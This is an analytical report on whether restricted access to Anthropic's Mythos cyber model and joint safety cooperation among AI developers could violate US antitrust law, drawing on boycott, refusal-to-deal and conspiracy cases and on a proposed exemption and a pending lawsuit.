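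But *Northwest* also helps her. The Court suggested that a group might be liable per se even if it still deals with a competitor, provided that its unequal terms put the competitor at a severe disadvantage. Anthropic's release of a filtered public model in June therefore doesn't necessarily end the argument. The Court was also lenient because buying cooperatives help small shops compete with large ones, a reason that doesn't apply to Apple, Google and Microsoft.

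### How best practices can keep a competitor out

Besides secrecy, Singh fears that the partners' best practices will become unofficial industry standards that newcomers can't meet. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court described how this can happen.

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Nearly all of it was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began selling a plastic version. The company asked the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, to approve plastic conduit in the next edition of its electrical code. Many state and local governments adopted that code as law, and many insurers and inspectors followed it, so products the code didn't approve were hard to sell.

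The largest steel conduit maker, Allied Tube, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic conduit proposal. They paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses for the recruits, told them where to sit and directed their votes by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied had broken none of the association's rules, and the fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes had some scientific basis. The jury accepted that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed the product was unsafe, but still found an unreasonable restraint of trade and awarded $3.8 million in damages, before trebling.

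The Supreme Court held that Allied's attempt to influence legislation did not make it immune from antitrust liability. In reaching that decision, the Court explained that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, sell or buy certain products. Competitors are allowed to set standards together because good standards help buyers, but only if safeguards prevent members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

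For Glasswing this is still hypothetical. In April Anthropic planned to work with leading security organisations on recommendations, which might cover software updates, secure design and "standards for regulated industries". Suppose Google, Microsoft and other partners helped to write a recommendation that every browser release be scanned by a model as capable as Mythos, and banks then refused any browser that hadn't been scanned. A small browser maker without access to such a model would be shut out however good its code was. A standard requiring browser makers to fix critical flaws within a week would avoid this problem, because they could use any tool to comply.

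### Two excluded firms

If a small browser maker and a small security-testing company had both asked for Mythos in April and not received it, each would need somewhat different facts to show that its exclusion restrained competition.

| | Browser maker | Security vendor |
|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Railroad* | Competing partners controlled access, and no other reasonable method would have made its browser secure enough to compete | Competing partners controlled access, and it could not offer competitive testing with other models or human experts |
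| *Associated Press* | Apple, Google or Microsoft had power over its admission under a common plan, and lack of access was a handicap | CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks had that power under a common plan, and lack of access was a handicap |
| *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* | Competing partners jointly shut it out, and had market power in browsers or sole access to something essential for making them | Competing partners jointly shut it out, and had market power in security testing or sole access to something essential for it |
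| *Allied Tube* | Competing partners shaped a browser standard without proper safeguards, and the standard cost it customers | Competing partners shaped a testing standard without proper safeguards, and the standard cost it contracts |

The browser maker's strongest argument is that Apple, Google and Microsoft have market power, since they make most of the browsers people use. Harm would be harder to prove. Many small browsers are built on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code, and receive Google's fixes along with everyone else. A company that wrote its own browser engine has a better claim, but it would still have to show that weaker security lost it users or business customers, which would be difficult because people rarely choose a browser by comparing lists of repaired flaws.

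The security vendor has roughly the opposite problem. Its market has many sellers, so it would struggle to show that the partners dominate it. But finding flaws is the service it sells, and it could document a lost contract. A letter from a client who had chosen CrowdStrike for its access to Mythos would be strong evidence. The vendor would then have to address Zaitsev's remark about Opus 4.6 and explain why it couldn't have used OpenAI's programme instead. Anthropic's later test of Opus 5.5, in which the public safeguards stopped every attempt at a cyber operation, would help to show that an ordinary Claude account was no substitute, at least by the time of the test.

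Since October both companies have been able to apply for a tier of the Cyber Verification Program. If Anthropic accepted them, their claim would mostly cover losses over about six months. Their case under *Terminal Railroad* looks weak, because other models were available or soon would be, and Mythos has no natural barrier to rivals like the river at St. Louis. *Associated Press* suits them better, as they would only need to show that exclusion put them at a competitive disadvantage, but they would also have to prove that their competitors had power over admission.

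### If Anthropic alone decides

The main reply to Singh is that no public evidence shows that any partner voted on or vetoed another firm's admission. Anthropic announced that it was giving access to the organisations it named, and Axios reported in June that the AI companies themselves decided who got in.

Plaintiffs in the older cases could prove joint action much more easily. The railroads had written their veto into a contract, and the Associated Press acknowledged its bylaws. Northwest did not dispute before the Supreme Court that its members had acted together, and Allied Tube conceded that it had conspired with other steel interests. An excluded browser maker would have to prove the joint action that those defendants had put in writing or conceded.

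The Glasswing contracts are private, so the lack of evidence that partners can veto new members doesn't show that they can't. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are competitors and both got in, which is weak evidence against a veto. But the fourteen railroads at St. Louis also competed with one another, and they still controlled who joined next. A contract clause giving partners a say in admissions would be much stronger evidence of a veto, as would a message in which a partner objected to a particular applicant. A plaintiff would also want the records of Anthropic's "close collaboration" with partners before it expanded the programme in June.

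The legal treatment of a refusal would depend on how many partners had objected. If Google alone persuaded Anthropic to refuse a browser maker, their agreement would be vertical and a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. If Google, Apple and Microsoft pressed for the refusal together, the refusal would be much closer to a classic boycott. The three might also have reached an understanding without meeting, if each joined because Anthropic had assured it that the others had agreed to keep smaller browser makers out. That would be a hub-and-spoke agreement, a horizontal agreement reached through a common supplier or customer.

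Even a successful boycott claim wouldn't force Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone. The order that the U.S. Supreme Court approved in *Associated Press* let the cooperative restrict admission as long as an applicant's local competitors had no power over the decision and the cooperative didn't consider the effect on competition. Under a similar order, Anthropic could keep its identity checks and security requirements but would have to stop partners from influencing decisions about their own competitors.

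If Anthropic chose the partners by itself, the boycott theory fails as applied to the model, however badly the browser maker was hurt. The browser maker would then have to challenge the terms of the partners' contracts or sue under section 2, under which a single firm has wide freedom to turn customers away.

The theory would still apply to the practices that partners share. If partners agreed among themselves to keep useful security methods from outsiders, that would be their own joint decision, regardless of who admitted them to the programme, and it would resemble the Associated Press rule against supplying news to non-members. The published record so far suggests the opposite, because Anthropic promised to share what it learned so that the whole industry could benefit. A plaintiff would have to find that partners had nonetheless agreed to withhold something, and then show that competitors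 were worse off without it.

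## The view that a developer may lawfully choose its users

A chemical supplier may choose its customers by selling dangerous reagents to laboratories but refusing to post them to private addresses. Nobody would call the laboratories a cartel, even though many of them compete. The case for restricted access is that Anthropic does much the same with Mythos, in that it sells buyers it trusts a product that could do great damage if misused, and limits what they may do with it.

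Almost no one has published this argument in defence of Glasswing. The lawyers who come closest were writing about cooperation between AI developers, and the leading court cases are about telephone networks, ski passes and music licences. Where this section applies those cases to Mythos, the reasoning is this report's own.

### The security reasons

A developer's reasons matter because a court is more tolerant of a refusal that has a sound business purpose. Anthropic's reason in April was that it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Once it did, it wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, and it planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers in the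 meantime. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose work benefits firms outside the programme too.

Anthropic announced how it planned to end the scarcity, which a company that wanted scarcity for its own sake would be unlikely to do, and it released a filtered model nine weeks later. It may still have profited from the scarcity, but the law doesn't require a seller to show that it gained nothing from refusing to sell.

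### The freedom to turn a customer away

US law has protected a seller's choice of customers for more than a century. In *United States v. Colgate & Co* (1919), the government had indicted a soap maker that announced resale prices and refused to supply dealers who ignored them. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid this, provided that the company did not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. A year later, in a case about the tyre-valve maker A. Schrader's Son, the Court explained that this protection covers a manufacturer's own choice of dealers but not agreements that bind dealers to charge fixed prices.

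*Colgate* protects Anthropic when it turns an applicant away on its own judgement. But Anthropic also makes partners promise to use Mythos only for defence, and *Colgate* doesn't cover that promise because it is part of a contract. A court would judge it under the rule of reason.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks antitrust law might prevent competing developers from pausing together, but sees little concern in each pausing on its own, because section 1 requires an agreement. A developer's right to withhold a model from everyone does not settle whether it may withhold the model from some, because giving the model to Google but not to a small browser maker, or the reverse, helps one compete against the other, while withholding it from both leaves their relative positions unchanged. The defence of selective release therefore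 also depends on the law on refusals to deal.

The main modern authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (*Trinko*, 2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, to let competitors use parts of its network. When many of the competitors' orders went unfilled, regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, sued Verizon under section 2. The Court held that the firm had no claim.

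The Court gave three reasons for distrusting forced sharing. It can discourage both the owner and its competitors from investing. It makes judges set prices and other terms, which they do badly. It also pushes competitors into negotiations that could help them collude. The second reason seems especially strong for Mythos. A judge who ordered Anthropic to admit a security vendor would have to decide what the vendor should pay, which safeguards Anthropic should lift, how many employees could use the model and what should happen when a new version came out.

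Anthropic couldn't rely on the whole opinion, however. The Court also gave weight to the fact that two regulators already policed Verizon's treatment of its competitors, which left antitrust law with little to add. No regulator polices access to Mythos in this way. The US government helps review applicants for the riskiest tier, but presumably to protect power grids and payment systems rather than excluded competitors.

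### The ski-pass exception

The best-known exception to this freedom comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It repeatedly demanded a larger share of the proceeds, then cancelled the pass. The smaller company in effect offered to buy the larger company's tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused. The Court upheld a jury verdict for the smaller company because the jury could infer that the larger one had given up short-term profit to weaken a competitor. The larger company had offered no efficiency justification. The Court also stressed that the larger company had ended an arrangement that began when the market was competitive, rather than merely rejecting a novel proposal.

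In *Trinko* the Court placed *Aspen* at or near the outer boundary of section 2. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) point out that even the three justices who did not join that opinion said nothing in favor of *Aspen*. The Court reaffirmed *Trinko* five years later.

*Aspen* would give little support to an excluded browser maker's claim. Anthropic had never supplied it with Mythos and doesn't make a browser, so Anthropic would gain nothing obvious by weakening a browser maker. A firm that sells a vulnerability scanner built on Claude would be a better plaintiff. It competes with Anthropic's own scanner, and it may have used Claude for security work for months before the filters on newer public models began to block that work, which is closer to the cancelled ski pass in *Aspen*. But the firm can apply for approval, and Anthropic has a security reason for the filters, whereas the ski company had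 no justification to offer.

The scanner firm's one good answer to *Trinko* is that Anthropic already sells Mythos to many customers and has a price list for it. The Court distinguished Verizon's case from that of Otter Tail, a power company that lost in 1973, partly because Verizon did not sell the withheld parts of its network to anyone in the ordinary course of business. Otter Tail carried electricity over its lines for some customers but refused to do so for others, and on this point Anthropic looks more like Otter Tail. However, Otter Tail controlled the transmission lines that its would-be customers needed, while a scanner firm can build on another developer's model.

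### Many contracts with one supplier

About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June, presumably on similar terms. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) explains in comments to the US antitrust agencies that similar contracts aren't enough for a conspiracy. A hub-and-spoke agreement needs not only a supplier (the hub) and its customers (the spokes) but also an agreement that connects the customers (the rim). ICLE notes that franchisees who all accept the same quality standards have not conspired with one another, and that uniform contracts can't substitute for an agreement among customers even when a dominant company imposes them.

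In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a claim about hotels' use of the same pricing software, even if each hotel knew that the others used it. The software based each hotel's recommendations on that hotel's own data and public prices, not on its competitors' confidential information. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reads the case to mean that competitors who each choose the same tool have not, by doing so, agreed with each other to use it (*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026).

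Courts have found a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, where the arrangement made sense to each firm only if its competitors joined in. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. It demanded that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that its own cinemas had already shown. A distributor that complied alone would have risked losing business to the others. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because the distributors largely complied, knowing that each had received the same demand.

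The retailer Toys "R" Us wanted toy makers to stop selling its bestselling toys to discount warehouse clubs. The manufacturers didn't want to lose those sales to their rivals, so the retailer relayed assurances among them that the others would go along. In 2000, an appeals court upheld a finding of conspiracy. In the e-books case, Apple brought large publishers together in a plan that raised the price of electronic books. According to ICLE, the evidence included direct communications among the publishers about a collective strategy and active orchestration by Apple.

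Signing up for Mythos is different because JPMorganChase gains by finding flaws in its own software whether or not another bank does the same. It might even prefer to be the only bank that does. Its decision to sign up can therefore be explained without any understanding with a competitor.

The analysis would change if Anthropic asked for something that a partner would refuse to do alone. Suppose it asked CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks to hold back their new scanners until a common date. Neither would want to lose early sales unless it expected the other to wait. A court could therefore infer that they had agreed if both complied after Anthropic told them of each other's position. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) notes that an agreement can be tacit, even a wink and a nod, and that a plaintiff can prove it with circumstantial evidence.

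### When a refusal counts as a boycott

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *NYNEX Corp. et al. v. Discon, Inc.* (1998), an excluded firm would not prove a per se illegal boycott just by proving that Anthropic's security reasons were false.

Discon removed obsolete telephone equipment. It alleged that the purchasing company for New York's local telephone monopoly had dropped it for a competitor that charged more. The monopoly could pass the extra cost on to telephone customers, and the purchasing company received a year-end rebate. Discon refused to take part in the scheme and went out of business.

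The Court accepted that such conduct hurt consumers, but it unanimously declined to apply the per se rule. It held that in boycott cases the rule covers only horizontal agreements among direct competitors. Discon therefore had to prove harm to competition itself, not just to one competitor, even if the buyer might have hoped to drive Discon out of the market. The Court reasoned that otherwise any business decision made out of nepotism or personal pique could become an antitrust case with triple damages.

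Singh suspects that security may be a pretext. Even if she is right, a bad motive couldn't turn one supplier's refusal into a group boycott.

The Court distinguished *Klor's*, a 1959 case in which ten appliance manufacturers and their distributors agreed with a department store, Broadway-Hale, to stop selling to a small shop nearby or to charge it more. The per se rule applied, even though many other appliance shops remained, because the suppliers had also agreed among themselves. The equivalent here would be for CrowdStrike to get Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to agree with one another to refuse access to a small security vendor. No public evidence suggests this has happened. But under *Klor's* the horizontal agreement could be among the developers instead of the partners, so a vendor that all three had turned down would want to know whether they had discussed it.

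### Whether restricted release adds to supply

Anthropic's best argument under the rule of reason may be that restricted access increased the supply of AI. The company had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. If the alternative was to keep the model in-house, giving more than 50 organisations access increased its use and the amount of software repaired. This argument is legally stronger than an appeal to safety alone, because courts readily count extra output as a benefit to competition.

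The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979). Composers and publishers had pooled the rights to their music in two organisations, ASCAP and BMI. Each sold broadcasters a blanket licence to play anything in its catalogue for one fee. CBS challenged this as price fixing and a concerted refusal to deal, among other things. It had held blanket licences from both organisations since the late 1940s and had never sought any other kind from them, according to the opinion as reprinted in Picker (2025), a set of course materials. Competing composers were in a sense selling at a common price, but the Court declined to condemn the licence per se because it was a different product from the individual songs, one that no composer could have offered alone, and because composers remained free to license their own songs separately.

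If a court found that Glasswing partners had agreed to pool what they learned, they could defend the pool in the same way. Many companies rely on the same open-source code, and dozens of teams comparing results will probably find more of its flaws than one team alone. But ASCAP and BMI offered their licences to broadcasters generally, so the decision helps to explain why competitors may create a product together, but not why they may deny other competitors access to it.

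The argument about supply has also weakened. In April it was plausible that the only alternative to restricted release was no release. Since June the public has had the same underlying model with a filter, so Anthropic would have to show that it couldn't safely give the unfiltered version to more people. Opening applications to a wider group in October helps Anthropic argue that it has extended access as its controls improved.

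### Whether the limit to defensive use is necessary

If partners did have an agreement with each other, some of its terms could still avoid per se treatment under the doctrine of ancillary restraints. A restraint is ancillary if it is part of a larger, lawful collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. In a Ninth Circuit case that ICLE cites, two agencies that supplied travelling nurses worked together, and one promised not to recruit the other's staff. Such a promise between competitors could be per se illegal on its own, but the court applied the rule of reason because the promise was reasonably related to the collaboration, which let the agencies fill more posts.

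An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if they call it a collaboration. American Airlines and JetBlue described their alliance in the north-eastern United States as a joint venture, but the First Circuit ruled against them. The alliance had reduced the number of flights, and the airlines lacked reliable evidence for the benefits they claimed, which they could in any case have achieved by less restrictive means.

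The rule that partners may use Mythos only for defence passes this test fairly easily. If partners could attack other people's systems with the model, or hire it out to someone who would, restricting access would be pointless. Partners remain free to set their own prices, sell their own products and use other developers' models. The rule does go further than security requires, since using Mythos to improve a spreadsheet program would endanger nobody. But an excluded competitor has little reason to complain, because the more strictly Anthropic confines partners to finding and fixing flaws, the less they can use the model to improve their products in ways that competitors can't match. Singh wants the Justice Department to examine how Anthropic enforces this limit.

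Keeping out a qualified firm is harder to defend. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, wants the agencies to protect many kinds of AI collaboration, including safety testing. But he would not protect "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification" (Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). Account security rules have an obvious technical justification. Anthropic's early preference for organisations whose code affects the most people arguably had one too, while Anthropic was still learning how to supervise the model. That justification is less persuasive now that even an individual researcher can apply for Mythos.

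### Lawyers who think existing law leaves enough room

Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the debate over an antitrust waiver understates how much frontier developers can already do together on safety, through several existing avenues that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a similar view among unnamed antitrust experts who were asked about competing developers that agree to slow or coordinate releases. Most saw no need for an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to give guidance. One thought that the rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation but warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

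These lawyers were considering joint action by developers, which is harder to defend than one developer's choice of customers. If existing law leaves room for some coordination between developers, it should leave more for ordinary sales by one of them. That inference holds only while the developer acts alone. The first consumer lawsuit in this area also concerns joint action. The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

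### Investors, complaints and monopoly power

Several of Anthropic's partners shouldn't be treated as ordinary customers. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in the company and resell its models. Microsoft also resells them, and all three companies develop their own AI models. Their investments don't make them part of Anthropic, so any understanding they reach with it counts as an agreement under section 1.

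The reply is that a supplier doesn't enter a horizontal agreement every time it deals with a competitor. Leegin, a maker of handbags and accessories, sold through both independent shops and its own. A retailer argued that this made Leegin's pricing policy a horizontal agreement, but in 2010 the Fifth Circuit treated the policy as vertical and applied the rule of reason. Anthropic's resale contracts with Google would probably get the same treatment. A promise by Google to delay Gemini would not, because it would have nothing to do with distributing Claude.

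A second objection is that partners may have influenced admissions. Anthropic can answer that listening to customers is different from conspiring with them. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984). Monsanto had dropped Spray-Rite, a discount herbicide distributor, after other distributors complained about its prices. The Court said that complaints followed by a termination were not enough to prove a conspiracy, because manufacturers hear from their distributors all the time and must be able to act on what they learn. A plaintiff also needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the manufacturer acted independently. Spray-Rite had such evidence and won. An email in which CrowdStrike criticised an applicant's security record would prove little by itself, but a reply in which Anthropic promised to keep the applicant out would be much stronger evidence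 of a conspiracy.

The third objection is that a developer with monopoly power shouldn't have the same freedom as an ordinary seller. Berin, Suzor and Cerione observe in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* that a handful of companies largely control AI's chips, cloud infrastructure and language models. But a handful of strong suppliers is not a monopoly, and OpenAI soon had a model that rivalled Mythos Preview on at least one cyber test. A plaintiff would need to show that Anthropic had lasting power in a particular market, perhaps one for unfiltered models that can find flaws.

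The right to refuse access may be less secure than it appears under *Trinko*, because selective access can still support a case under section 2 of the Sherman Act. The Network Law Review reports that in June 2025 a federal court in New Jersey let the government proceed with a claim that Apple maintains a smartphone monopoly partly by withholding critical access points from developers. The court did not decide whether the claim was true.

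In a *New York University Law Review* note, Schoen argues for a narrow reading of *Trinko* that judges a company's refusal to deal against its earlier dealings or its dealings with third parties. Anthropic's published prices and conditions would provide such a baseline. A judge could order Anthropic to offer an excluded vendor the terms it already gives similar vendors, which would involve much less central planning than the Court feared in *Trinko*. The judge would still have to decide whether the vendor was safe to admit.

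Even if Anthropic had a monopoly over the model, favouring its own scanner would not automatically be unlawful. In *Trinko* the Court said that a plaintiff who accuses a company of using one monopoly to gain another must show a dangerous probability that the company will monopolise the second market. The market for finding software flaws has many sellers, and several of them can build on OpenAI's or Google's models.

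## The view that joint security decisions need an antitrust exemption

US law gives Anthropic wide freedom to restrict Mythos on its own, but doing so protects the public less once other developers have comparable models. If Anthropic admits only vetted defenders while a competitor sells a similar model to anyone, attackers will use the competitor's model, and Anthropic will have given up sales for little security benefit. The developers could solve this by agreeing to restrict their models for the same period. Supporters of an antitrust exemption think such agreements may be necessary, and that a careful company lawyer would forbid them under current law.

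Before any of the access programmes existed, Felstead (2025) proposed legal protection for safety cooperation between developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which drafts legislative proposals, make a similar case in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They advised the sponsors of a bill that would create an exemption, so they write as advocates.

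### Why one developer's restriction may achieve little

The Law Reform Institute's members worry most about distillation. A Chinese company that distils a strong American model can publish the weights of the result (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Nobody can then monitor how people use it, and users can cheaply undo any training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Giving a new American model only to trusted partners at first would delay the copying. But if several American companies have similar models, access to any one of them could be enough for distillation, so the companies would have to restrict access together.

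They would gain a few months at most. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. Just Security also cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which estimated that models whose weights anyone can download trailed closed models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

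A joint restriction might also have to cover more than the access programmes do. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Fable, Anthropic's filtered public model. If Kratsios is right, developers who wanted to stop the copying would have to hold back their public models too, which would cost them far more than restricting a version for security specialists.

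Developers have reasons to act together besides China. A recent executive order called for developers to voluntarily let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. A developer otherwise willing to allow 90 days might fear falling two months behind its competitors, but it might agree if they all did the same.

Felstead focuses on a pause in development, which goes much further than restricted access. He cites a 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. He thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Similarly, a developer may be willing to limit a release only if its competitors do the same.

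This dependence on competitors also makes the arrangement legally dangerous. A developer that gives up sales because it expects its competitors to do the same resembles the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, whereas a bank that signs up for Mythos does not.

### Agreements to hold back

An agreement to sell less harms buyers much as an agreement to charge more does, because scarcity raises prices and leaves some buyers with nothing. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn both per se because both are so likely to be anticompetitive.

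Felstead notes two exceptions to the per se rule from the same case. A court may decline to apply the rule if it has little experience with the type of arrangement, or if the product couldn't exist without some agreement among competitors. Football teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules before they can play each other. Developers couldn't easily use the second exception, because each of them can release a model by itself. They would do better to argue that no court has considered a joint limit on the release of a tool for breaking into computers. A court might then apply the rule of reason, but the developers could still lose.

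The risk also depends on how developers arrange to hold back. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed four versions of a scheme in which developers pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and Felstead assessed each one.

| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
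| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with the same auditor, and pauses if its own model or a competitor's fails | Uncertain; it works like a joint restraint, but independent and objective tests might earn the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | They contract with each other to have their models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable, with a danger of per se treatment |
| Legal requirement | Nothing to each other; the law obliges them to pause | None |

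The same distinctions would apply to a joint limited release. There would probably be no agreement if OpenAI read Anthropic's published admission rules and decided to adopt something similar, but there clearly would be one if each promised the other to keep its model from the public until September. A common auditor could become the hub of a hub-and-spoke agreement, because each developer would accept that a competitor's failed test could stop its own sales.

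Felstead points out that developers would want firm commitments, a way to check on each other and some penalty for cheating before they trusted a joint pause, but that all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

OpenAI has already published a promise of this general kind in its charter, which commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it presumably couldn't assist a competitor without that competitor's consent. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks the resulting deal might unlawfully restrict output, but adds that the promise is so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

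### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ethical ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public health and safety. The concern was plausible, since a client who hires the cheapest engineer may get a worse bridge, but the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". As Felstead explains, the statute reflects a decision by Congress that competition produces better results, and courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

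Developers who agreed to delay their models would make nearly the same argument. They could say that a 90-day limit on one kind of model is much narrower than a ban on all competitive bidding. Felstead suggests that the cases also differ because the harm from frontier AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who were neither buyers nor sellers. He thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that any such ruling would come after years of litigation, and that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

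One of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted objects to weighing safety against competition at all. This expert thinks that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, that the antitrust agencies have no expertise in it, and that once they took safety into account, they would face demands to consider whatever other social goals were in fashion.

A better defence might rest on innovation rather than safety. Developers could argue that a joint limited release makes distillation harder, which protects the return on their research and encourages them to build better models. Courts count innovation as a benefit to competition. However, the developers would have to explain why each couldn't detect and block copiers on its own, and they would be admitting that the restriction protects their profits.

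*Professional Engineers* is less of a threat to ordinary safety talks. The engineers lost because they had agreed not to compete on price. Two developers who share information about a dangerous behaviour, then decide separately how to respond, face much less antitrust risk.

### Whether fear of antitrust law deters cooperation

Meserole's testimony is the best public evidence that companies are holding back for legal reasons. According to Just Security, he said that the information needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies. He also said that antitrust law had made the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

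Each company sees only part of a campaign. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the exemption bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If Anthropic told OpenAI which networks and usage patterns it had linked to those accounts, OpenAI could look for the same operators among its own customers. Such information has little to do with prices or product plans, so it is hard to see why sharing it would be illegal.

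Countering distillation is legally riskier than identifying it. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to close the accounts of everyone on a shared list, the agreement would look like a group boycott. A wrongly listed start-up might sue all three. The companies could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and each deciding for itself whom to ban.

Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, and some of what he said shows that they do cooperate. In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, although Felstead notes that few details are public. The Forum also has a fund for independent safety research. So the claim in Just Security that American companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation seems a little too strong, at least when it comes to identifying distillation. The article's better point is that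 SpaceXAI, start-ups and smaller developers are not members of the Forum.

The evidence from joint testing is weaker. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models, but only on those already public. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. A simpler explanation is that neither company wanted its main competitor to study an unfinished product, and an exemption wouldn't change that.

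Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers when they speak off the record. This is believable, because a researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour and has to wait weeks for legal advice may well give up on calling a colleague at another company. But the article concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation, and Felstead accepts that most kinds of safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge.

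Events in September also count against the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption to start working with others on safety. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reports. Antitrust advice has probably slowed the work on distillation, but it evidently hasn't stopped the largest developers from talking. None of this evidence shows that they would restrict their models together if the law allowed it.

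### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

Those statements by Altman and Lehane are now evidence in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The case is about how fast companies develop AI, not who may use Mythos or other restricted models. It is still relevant to joint security decisions because the plaintiffs treat a public discussion of safety among competitors as an illegal agreement.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the case on 18 September in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the four companies made the agreement largely on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis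 Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. The headline of Law360's report, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, quotes the phrase at the centre of the accusation.

The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements rather than internal documents or confidential witnesses. As quoted by Stan, it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government could help by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs argue that the companies therefore knew they were coordinating, and that they showed intent by going ahead without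 a waiver.

This last argument seems unfair to Amodei, because asking for permission to do something isn't the same as doing it. If courts accepted the argument, companies would have a reason to stop asking.

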